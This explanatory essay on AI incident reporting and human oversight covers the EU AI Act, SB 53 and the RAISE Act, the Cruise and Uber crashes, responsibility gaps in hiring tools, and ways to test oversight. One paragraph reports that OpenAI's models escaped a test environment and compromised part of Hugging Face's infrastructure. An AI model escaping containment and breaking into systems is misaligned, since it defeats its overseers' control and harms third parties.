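Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. For hiring, Articles 20 and 26 apply only from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu. On paper, providers must therefore report serious incidents sixteen months before employers must tell them about any. It is unclear how much the reporting duty achieves in the meantime, as with the right to an explanation. Employers can cover this period by writing the whole reporting path into their contracts now.

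### Incident deadlines for frontier developers

Two US states have also set reporting deadlines, but for the companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the two laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report.

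California's 15-day deadline matches the usual limit in Article 73, but the California and New York laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants would fall far below that threshold, but Article 73 could cover it. New York's shorter deadline therefore does not mean that the state protects job applicants better.

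The closer European counterpart is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. California's definition also has limits. For example, it counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that damages only computers might not qualify.

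### Air traffic control as a working model

Air traffic control is an example of a regular two-way flow. Gaube and colleagues describe controllers who use AI to predict aircraft paths and possible collisions. The system logs every action a controller takes, along with voice communications between controllers, pilots and supervisors, so investigators do not have to rely on someone having written a good report.

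When an incident occurs, supervisors inform the design, management, safety and legal teams, which report to regulators if necessary. Safety engineers find the causes of the problems controllers report and turn them into technical specifications. Experienced controllers compare observations across sectors to find common AI errors. Developers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected.

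Information also travels down. Regulators send out new rules and warnings about risks, and the internal teams tell controllers how procedures will change. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. Many organisations have a basic backup that allows all aircraft to land safely if the main system fails.

Hiring could adopt two of these practices fairly easily. Air traffic organisations log AI errors even when they do not cause a safety incident. Employers could likewise record the wrong scores that managers catch, since a busier manager might miss the same fault later. Air traffic engineers also replay incidents, and the provider could similarly run stored interviews through each new recogniser before releasing it. During a long test, people would have to assess the interviews themselves, much as controllers fall back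 on their backup system.

The comparison has limits. Gaube and colleagues describe how information should flow but do not measure how often messages get through. In the near-collision described earlier, a controller failed to tell a colleague about a conflict, despite working in one of the most regulated industries. Problems are also easier to detect in aviation than in hiring, because radar shows when two aircraft come too close, while no instrument shows when an employer has rejected a good candidate.

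### What Cruise knew and what it reported

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the two companies' boards, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video of the whole crash and relied on it to show what had happened. They did not mention the dragging, and internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly.

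The company's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left it out. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

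Cruise already had the video and filed its first report within a day, but the crucial fact was lost between the people who knew it and the people who told the regulators. More sensors or a faster deadline would not have solved this problem. A mandatory question such as "Did the vehicle move after the collision?" would have made the fact much harder to omit. Cruise's staff also assumed that showing a video was the same as telling someone what it contained. An acknowledgement is therefore more useful if the recipient restates the main fact. In the hiring example, the provider might reply, "You report that version 5.2 loses words for non-native speakers with poor audio, and that you have stopped scoring."

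### What incident reports leave out

Honest reports can also contain too little information to be useful. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 safety reports about AI-enabled devices in the US and judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. AI may therefore have played a part in anywhere from 25% to 60% of the events, a range too wide for regulators to judge how serious the problem is.

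In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly found the US reporting system insufficient for assessing whether AI-enabled devices are safe and effective, after examining adverse event reports for about 950 of them. Both papers show that a long-standing reporting system can collect many reports without revealing what the AI did. They concern medical devices in one country, so they do not establish how well employers will report.

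Their findings matter for Europe because the AI Act leaves harm to health from AI medical devices to the existing device reporting system. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights law for these devices. If the existing system's forms do not record the model version or what the software recommended, the AI Act's reporting duty will not supply that information.

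Unreported problems are harder to study. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)139* (2021) cites surveys in which people who felt discriminated against were reluctant to report it. Possible reasons include doubting that they would succeed, not knowing their rights, finding it hard to provide evidence and fearing retaliation. Applicants may also never learn that software recognised their speech incorrectly, so an employer should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its system is fair.

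### Is mandatory reporting worth the cost?

Without a legal duty to report problems, the companies with the most embarrassing information have the strongest reasons to withhold it. Mandatory reports also let an authority connect cases that look isolated to each employer. But the duty can produce so many reports that the authority misses the important ones.

Suppose an authority can investigate 50 reports a month and receives 60, of which 20 reveal serious faults. If it chose at random, it would investigate about 17 of those 20. If companies feared fines and reported every doubtful case, the total might rise to 500 with still only 20 serious faults, and the authority would investigate about two of them. It would do better by sorting the reports first, but only if they contained enough information to sort them by.

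The Commission's "large scale" test is meant to filter out reports that require no action. That reduces overload, but could exclude small early cases that would give a warning. Sending those cases to the provider under Article 72 is a sensible compromise, since the provider can combine them and report once they form a pattern. But the provider also has a commercial interest in not finding a pattern. Authorities could occasionally ask a sample of employers what they had reported to the provider and compare the answers with the provider's records.

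Fear of liability can also make reports vaguer. A lawyer who worries that every sentence may become evidence will remove guesses about the cause, which are often what an engineer most needs. Aviation partly avoids this with a confidential channel, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, except for accidents and crimes. A similar channel for AI could encourage hiring managers and engineers to report near misses, but it should not replace the duty to report serious harm. Under a purely voluntary system, Cruise could have omitted the dragging without penalty.

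Better forms would make reporting easier and the reports more useful. The European Commission published a draft template for serious incidents alongside its guidance. For a hiring system, a report should at least identify the software version, the dates, the number of people affected, what the system produced, what the human reviewer did and what remains unknown. Most of these fields can be filled in automatically from the employer's logs, which leaves the compliance officer more time to explain what happened. A cautious lawyer can also use the field for unknowns to record a suspected cause without presenting it as a fact.

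## Where responsibility is lost between layers

Every message on the reporting path needs somebody whose job is to send it. Responsibility is lost when nobody has that job, when two people each leave it to the other, or when the person who has it lacks the information or power to do it. A company can also shift responsibility by changing how the law classifies a system or its user. These problems need different fixes. Training helps little until someone is assigned the duty, and assigning it helps little unless that person can stop the system.

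### Products with no deployer

The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for training overseers, keeping logs and suspending a risky system, but some products have no deployer. Gaube and colleagues describe one example, automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose and software adjusts an insulin pump, often while the patient sleeps. The main overseer is the patient, or sometimes a parent or school nurse.

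The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. That is sensible, because patients could hardly run a compliance programme for their own pumps. But it also means that no deployer owes these users the training and support that Article 26(2) requires for an employee who oversees a system.

The task is still demanding, because the sensor can give a false low reading, the wireless connection can drop, and the patient has to notice when the display does not match symptoms such as shaking or sweating. Gaube and colleagues list alarm fatigue and trusting the system over physical symptoms among the risks. Clinicians configure the pump and review its data later, and the manufacturer provides initial training, but neither monitors it overnight, so the product's design has to make up for this. For example, the pump could return to a preset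 rate and alert a chosen contact if its readings become unreliable and the patient does not respond.

### Two overseers who rely on each other

The hiring case has the opposite problem. It has two designated overseers, the technician and the compliance officer, and because either can stop the scoring module, it could easily be unclear who is responsible for doing so. The technician might report a gap between two groups and wait for the officer to judge whether it is unfair. The officer might assume that the technician would already have stopped the module if the gap were serious, and the module would keep scoring applicants in the meantime.

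Adding a second overseer can make a check less likely. Suppose a technician working alone investigates 70% of suspicious patterns. If an officer is added and each investigates only 40% because they expect the other to do it, then between them they investigate 64%, assuming their choices are independent. Adding the officer increases the share investigated only if each still investigates more than about 45%.

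In air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues see a similar risk between controllers and their supervisors. The risk also arises between organisations. IAPP describes a misconception among deployers that their duties under the Act are "the vendor's job". A provider, in turn, may assume the deployer will catch whatever its own tests missed.

The employer can fix this by giving each person a different decision. Under the rule suggested earlier, the technician may stop the module and the officer decides whether to restart it. The technician should also be required to stop it when a measure passes the agreed limit, without waiting for a legal opinion. Both can still raise the alarm, but neither can assume that the other has made the decision for them.

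### Responsibility without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

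If an employer required a hiring manager to sign every rejection but displayed only the score, the manager could not know that the transcript was missing half an answer. The signature would still make the rejection look like a considered human decision.

Giving the manager more control is not always better. *Don't blame me* describes a dilemma in drone oversight. Blocking the most dangerous control options can make flights safer, but it also weakens the causal link between the overseer's actions and a crash, and in extreme cases turns the overseer into a scapegoat. The safer design may still be the right one, but an organisation that chooses it should accept responsibility for the choices it has taken away from the overseer.

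### Changing the classification

A recruitment system normally counts as high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, lists the four grounds for exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if one of these grounds applies.

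According to the blog, the European Commission's draft guidelines classify software that scores applicants' answers as high-risk, while CV parsers and interview schedulers can qualify for the Article 6(3) exception. Under the guidelines, a provider also cannot avoid high-risk status just by requiring human involvement. The interview tool's provider therefore has little chance of using the exception.

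A company that sells only transcription has a better argument, since turning speech into text resembles parsing a CV. Yet the errors in the hiring example begin with transcription. If the scoring provider builds transcription into its own product, it remains responsible for the whole product. But if the employer buys transcripts from one company and feeds them into another company's scoring software, perhaps nobody has tested the two together, and the transcription company may not have to give the employer any accuracy figures.

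A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons and register the system. The July 2026 amendments (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) simplify the registration but keep both duties. National authorities can request the provider's written assessment, but the article gives the employer no such right, so the employer should ask for a copy before buying.

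Article 25 can move responsibility in the other direction, from the provider to the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an employer may take on a provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

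An employer's legal role can depend partly on how another company promotes its product. Suppose a hiring manager pastes interview transcripts into a general chatbot and asks for scores out of 100. If the chatbot company has consistently excluded recruitment from its permitted uses, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system. If the company promotes the chatbot for almost any task, the chatbot already counts as high-risk under the draft, and the employer is probably only its deployer.

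The amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help the new one by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving targeted access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer whose manager ignored that restriction could have all of a provider's duties but no right under this article to the information needed to fulfil them. This exception is fair to a chatbot company that never agreed to support hiring, but it does not help the applicants. Data Protection Report recommends a policy and, ideally, technical controls to stop staff from accidentally making their employer a provider.

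### Must deployers follow the provider's oversight measures?

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that there is a much larger gap, because providers must specify oversight measures but "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice." If they are right, a provider could tell the employer to have someone listen to every doubtful passage, and the employer could lawfully ignore that instruction.

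Article 26, however, suggests that deployers are expected to implement the provider's oversight measures. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use a system in accordance with its instructions, which include those oversight measures. Paragraph 3, as reproduced by the European Commission, preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes sense only if the deployer is expected to implement them. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that paragraph 1 kept this wording after the July 2026 amendments.

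The claim is therefore too strong, although part of the argument for it holds up. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that deployers must follow instructions but doubt that this duty clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. The word "appropriate" leaves room for dispute, and no court can settle the question for hiring systems until the duty applies in December 2027. Much will depend on how specific the instructions are. Compliance with "play every passage marked as doubtful before rejecting an applicant" is easy to check, unlike compliance with "ensure suitable human review", which could mean almost anything.

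Precise instructions can also shift blame to the employer. Suppose the provider tells the employer to listen to every interview in full. For 5,000 interviews a month of 20 minutes each, this would take about 1,667 hours. An employer that bought the tool to save time will not do it, and the provider can point to the instructions when something goes wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues report that US software providers have sometimes passed risk management to end users in this way, which works badly when those users lack practical control. Before signing the contract, an employer should therefore estimate how many hours the instructions would take to follow, and reject any measure it cannot carry out.

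### Who must deal with automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. But the causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and the social environment, most of which the deployer controls. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions.

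In the hiring example, the provider could display "Do not rely too heavily on this score" on every screen. The employer could then give each manager a speed target that leaves no time to play the recordings. The managers would know about the bias and still accept the scores. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as only a requirement to notify. They argue that the article demands measures that work, because it requires oversight to be effective.

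They also consider it plausible that deployers share the duty for the causes they control. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but it requires competence, training and support, and a regulator could interpret these terms in light of Article 14. This reading is sensible because it makes deployers responsible for workload, which only they can change. However, an employer could argue that lawmakers would have mentioned the bias in Article 26 if they had meant to include it.

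Enforcement would be difficult even if both parties had the duty. A manager who accepts one wrong score may have been biased, tired or simply mistaken, and showing bias usually takes many decisions. Re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert testimony about those conditions, which could draw on timestamps showing how quickly people made decisions.

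Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which a provider sets a fairness limit that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the limit. Yet inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so the employer may conclude that the process was fair. The provider's limit does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law. If the provider, employer and court use different standards, a decision to accept the scores can look biased under one and reasonable under another.

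A provider worried about liability might also design the screen to encourage overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this could lead overseers to reject too many sound outputs. The provider would look careful, while the employer would pay for the extra work and some applicants' accurate scores would be overridden.

### Suppliers behind the provider

The provider may buy its speech recogniser from a supplier that the employer has never heard of. Suppose that after an update, the recogniser makes fewer errors overall but sometimes drops whole sentences. Missing sentences harm the scores more than scattered wrong words do, so the 15% limit in the instructions for use is now too high. The supplier knows what changed and the provider could test the effect on scores, but the hiring manager is still relying on the old limit.

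Gardhouse and colleagues note that model suppliers cannot foresee every risk that arises when another company combines a model with its own tools. They also find that the disclosure duties of general-purpose model suppliers are not specific enough to support hands-on oversight. The supplier therefore has to describe changes to the model, and the company building the product has to report how those changes affect it.

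Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify the necessary information, technical access and assistance in a written agreement. The amendment added AI models to the list of supplies covered. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. A provider that uses an open-source speech recogniser may therefore have nobody to ask about the recogniser's faults and must test each version itself.

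Article 25(5), which Eduverse reproduces, protects trade secrets in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention the supplier agreements in paragraph 4. However, Recital 88 says that suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets, which gives them some basis for refusing help that would do so.

Overseers rarely need those secrets. The hiring manager doesn't need the recogniser's training data or code, but does need to know that it drops sentences when the audio is poor. A good agreement keeps the design confidential but obliges the supplier to disclose error rates, known failures and planned updates. It should also state which of these facts the provider may pass on to customers. Otherwise, a confidentiality clause could stop the provider from warning the employer about a fault the supplier has disclosed.

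The employer's contract should require the provider to share the cause of any failure. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents but not specifically to report the results. Without such a clause, the employer could report a fault, receive a corrected version and never learn whether the cause lay in the recogniser, the scoring module or its own recording platform.

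### The Uber crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 shows how these losses can combine within one company. Uber was both the developer and the user of the test car, so no contract or trade secret stood between the people who knew about its limits and the people who oversaw it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its report in November 2019. It reconstructed the last seconds as follows:

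| Time before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down, as she had been for almost half a second |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down, with no warning |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay before acting | About to look up |
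| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Gave up control | Taking hold of the steering wheel |

In the technical layer, the software detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. It discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking. By a rough calculation, braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed at which the car hit her from 39 mph to below 20 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

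The interface gave the driver a fifth of a second's warning, far less than anyone needs to react. Her job also required her to look away from the road to monitor messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard. However, she was looking at a television show on her phone instead of this screen. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the time the car was moving.

Uber could have discovered this habit from its camera footage of the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and doing so was not a regular part of anyone's job. In October 2017, the company had also removed the second employee from its test cars, leaving one person to watch both the road and the screen. It had no dedicated safety manager to assess such risks.

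Regulation provided no backup. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for automated-vehicle tests, so no state official had to ask how Uber would keep a lone driver attentive. Federal regulators invited developers to publish safety self-assessments but did not require them to do so.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. The criminal case focused on the driver. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury later charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

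She was a moral crumple zone only in that she bore the criminal consequences of a failure to which a company and a state had also contributed. She still shared responsibility for the crash because, unlike the hiring manager who sees only a score, she could watch the road and had a working brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

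Reporting rules have since become stricter. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, with a first report on the most serious due within one day, a deadline that a June 2025 amendment extended to five days. These reports help regulators compare crashes across companies, but the Cruise case showed that a prompt report can omit the crucial fact. Crash reports would not have revealed in February 2018 that Uber had removed the second employee and seldom reviewed the video. The NTSB recommended measures that would have addressed that gap more directly. It asked federal regulators to make safety self-assessments mandatory, and Arizona to require a plan for managing inattentive drivers before approving a test.

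### Matching accountability to control

In *Taming Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gudela Grote, Sharon Parker and Kevin Crowston propose a theory of control–accountability alignment among AI developers and users. They argue that what people are accountable for should match what they can control. An organisation can correct a mismatch by giving a person more control or by moving the accountability to someone who already has the control.

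In the hiring example, a manager can answer for ignoring a clear warning about one transcript but not for a gap between groups that only the technician can see. The technician can answer for missing that gap if the employer supplies group data. If the employer refuses to collect the data, whoever made that decision should be accountable instead.

The theory is harder to apply when nobody has full control. The provider cannot choose applicants' microphones, the employer cannot change the model, and neither can predict every error. Dividing accountability strictly by control could leave nobody accountable for errors outside both parties' control. The employer should answer to applicants for these errors because it chose to use the system, and it can recover some of the cost from the provider by contract. *Taming Artificial Intelligence* is theoretical, so it does not establish how much matching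 accountability to control would reduce harm.

### A named owner for each handoff

Job descriptions usually cover what people do within their own teams, but handoffs between teams need an owner too. In the hiring example, somebody at the employer must receive the provider's update notices, check whether each update changes the 15% limit, and tell the managers. The sender should remain responsible for each message until the recipient acknowledges it.

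Lists of handoff owners go out of date quickly. If a process has six handoffs and each owner has a 20% chance of changing jobs within a year, the chance that all six names are still correct after a year is only about 26%. An employer can assign each handoff to a role with a named holder and a deputy, and send a test message every few months. The test would also reveal owners who are still in their jobs but have stopped reading the messages.

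### The four risk responsibilities in Commitment 8

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a more formal model. It is voluntary, and this part applies to companies whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires these companies to allocate four risk responsibilities. The last column applies them to the hiring example:

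| Responsibility | What it involves | Possible holder at the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risk and responding to incidents | The head of recruitment |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the risk owner and checking that the process works | The compliance officer |
| Risk assurance | Giving the board an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal audit |

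Separating ownership from monitoring and assurance is useful because the owner, the head of recruitment, wants to fill vacancies quickly and may be reluctant to stop the scoring. At Uber, someone responsible for assurance could have asked how often supervisors watched the drivers' videos and reported the answer to the board.

The Commission's report concentrates on this allocation, in Measure 8.1, because it identifies the greatest need for clarification there. Measure 8.2 may matter just as much for overseers, because it requires companies to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. A compliance officer with a clear title but no access to the logs would have responsibility without control. Measure 8.3, on healthy risk culture, requires companies to take steps to ensure that these people approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way.

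Commitment 8 allocates responsibilities within one company. It would not settle whether the supplier, the provider or the employer should have noticed that the new recogniser drops sentences. The employer still needs contracts that cover the handoffs between organisations, and an owner for each handoff.

### Clear assignments and scapegoats

Assigning responsibility clearly can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. Uber's safety driver had one of the clearest jobs in the company: to watch the road and take over when necessary. The people who removed her colleague and left the videos unwatched had less visible roles in the crash. A named overseer can also make a badly designed system look safe, which fits technology policy researcher Ben Green's wider criticism that human oversight can legitimise flawed systems.

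To protect overseers, an organisation should record what it owes them alongside what they must do. Leaving responsibility vague would not protect them, since the person nearest the failure is usually the easiest to find. For the hiring manager, the record would state how many reviews are required, how many hours are allowed for them, what information the screen provides, who can stop the scoring, and who approved these arrangements. The manager should be able to refuse the assignment without penalty if the hours or information are inadequate.

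After a failure, investigators could compare the record with actual working conditions before judging the manager. In Uber's case, such a record would have shown who decided that one person in the car was enough, though it would not have excused the driver for looking at her phone or bound a prosecutor.

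## Testing whether oversight works

An employer can record how many hours its reviewers have, what their screens display and who may stop the scoring, and still not know how many wrong scores the reviewers catch. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring that human oversight exists does not prove that it takes place. The employer may be able to check the arrangements in an afternoon by reading the paperwork, but to measure whether they reduce harm, it needs cases in which somebody knows the right answer. The hiring figures below are illustrative.

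### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act to fall between two extremes. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to check whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

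Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors already use them for other products. But a checklist may only confirm that a hiring manager has passed a course on automation bias, and that manager may still accept every score. A checklist is also never complete, because an auditor could always add another skill or a limit on shift length. Nobody has settled how often auditors should repeat the check.

An empirical test can expose that manager's mistakes and compare two designs of the screen. However, it needs staff who can run studies with people, and a reliable answer may take several studies. The result may not apply to another workplace, or even to the same one after a software update.

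Both approaches need a standard to test against. Such a standard is hard to set because definitions of fairness conflict and "remain aware" describes a state of mind. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that a company devises afterwards. An employer can reduce this risk by deciding before the test what counts as a serious error and what result would be too poor. Similarly, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations in *Human review* to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

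The three researchers suggest adding an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear result. Limiting tests to these cases saves money, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. Someone can confidently answer yes to "Is there a stop button?" even if the button has never worked. The technician can instead press the button in a test environment and check that scoring stops and no rejection goes out.

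A few successful drills prove less than they seem to. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the standard limit for a run of tests without a failure. After k successes, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

After ten successful drills, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 26%. The same formula applies to the scores that the warning tool doesn't flag. If a technician reassesses 60 of them and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 reassessments with no serious errors.

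### A measure for each link

A wrong score harms nobody if a warning appears, the manager notices it, judges the score correctly and completes the intervention. Preventing a repeat also requires somebody to acknowledge the manager's report and correct the fault. Each link needs its own measure, and each has a more convenient figure that could mislead the employer:

| Link | Measure | Convenient figure that can mislead |
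|---|---|---|
| Cue delivered | Share of seriously wrong scores with a warning on screen before the decision | Number of warnings sent |
| Cue noticed | Share of warnings after which the manager played the marked passages | Number of warnings the manager closed |
| Correct judgement | Share of wrong scores set aside, and share of sound scores set aside | Override rate |
| Intervention completed | Share of set-aside scores that no longer affect the shortlist | Clicks on "set aside" |
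| Message acknowledged | Share of reports whose recipient restated the main fact by the deadline | Automatic read receipts |
| Correction made | Share of affected applicants reassessed, and the error rate on the same recordings after the repair | Closed repair tickets |

Suppose that 200 of the month's 250 wrong scores carry a warning. Managers play the marked passages for 180 of them, or 90%, and set aside 140 of those 180, or 78%. If managers had noticed only 150 warnings and still set aside 140 scores, the total would be the same, but most of the failures would be missed warnings. The employer should then look at workload and the screen before paying for training in how to judge answers.

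The first link is the hardest to measure, because the employer has to find wrong scores that the tool did not flag. In a random sample of 675 interviews, a second assessor might find 34 serious errors, of which the tool had flagged 27 (79%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%). Several months of samples would narrow the interval.

Testing each link doesn't measure harm, even if every result is good. Suppose that people who assess an applicant from scratch make a serious error 10% of the time. Managers set aside 140 wrong scores and 95 sound ones, so about 14 applicants from the first group and 10 from the second receive a wrong assessment. Adding the 110 errors that nobody corrected leaves about 134 applicants with a seriously wrong result. That is a reduction of less than half from the original 250, even though managers set aside 56% of the wrong scores.

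This is why an evaluation working group at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed measuring the system's performance with and without oversight. The group, whose conclusions Langer and colleagues report, also proposed measuring costs, overseers' knowledge and mental workload, and how long an intervention takes to resolve a problem.

### What an override rate can hide

Reviewers in the running example set aside 235 of the 675 flagged scores, or 35%. In doing so they corrected 140 serious errors and set aside 95 sound scores. Someone who picked 235 flagged scores at random would have the same override rate but would correct only about 70 serious errors and set aside 165 sound scores.

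A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a good system or an inattentive reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That inference requires enough cases in which an override would be expected. A manager who normally sets aside 35% of alerts has only about a 0.2% chance of setting aside none of 14, so a month with 14 alerts and no overrides is worth discussing with the manager. But 14 unflagged scores will usually contain no serious error, so a manager who overrides none of them may still be reviewing carefully.

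Research on courts shows the same problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure alone could not show whether departing from the tool the other 30% of the time improved their decisions. In another study, only some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out relevant facts the algorithm lacked. People can also override the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

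Reviewers' own assessments are not enough to show that oversight works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

Override rates are more informative when read alongside the reassessed samples of accepted and set-aside scores suggested earlier. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If a manager correctly sets aside ten scores but the shortlist never changes, the interventions have failed.

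### Inserting errors on purpose

The most direct way to measure reviewers' judgement is to give them cases with known errors. Spain's AI supervisory agency proposes a "forced error" mode in a guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025). In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the organisation can test people for overconfidence. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and in training, then analyses how people responded.

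In the guideline's insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor passes by identifying the problem, marking the dose as wrong and entering the right one. In the welfare example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and an official has to correct it. Rejecting every output would not be enough to pass either test, because the person also has to supply the right answer.

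The guideline is not legally binding, and it does not set a number of errors, a pass mark or a schedule for repeating the test. Those choices determine how much the result means. Suppose the employer inserts 100 wrong scores and reviewers catch 70. With p as the share caught, n as the number inserted and z as 1.96, the statistician Edwin Wilson's formula for a 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

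This gives an interval of about 60% to 78%. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 errors, the rate would also be 70%, but the interval would run from 48% to 85%. If they caught 280 of 400, it would narrow to between 65% and 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%, the employer would need about 290 inserted errors for each of the two versions it compared.

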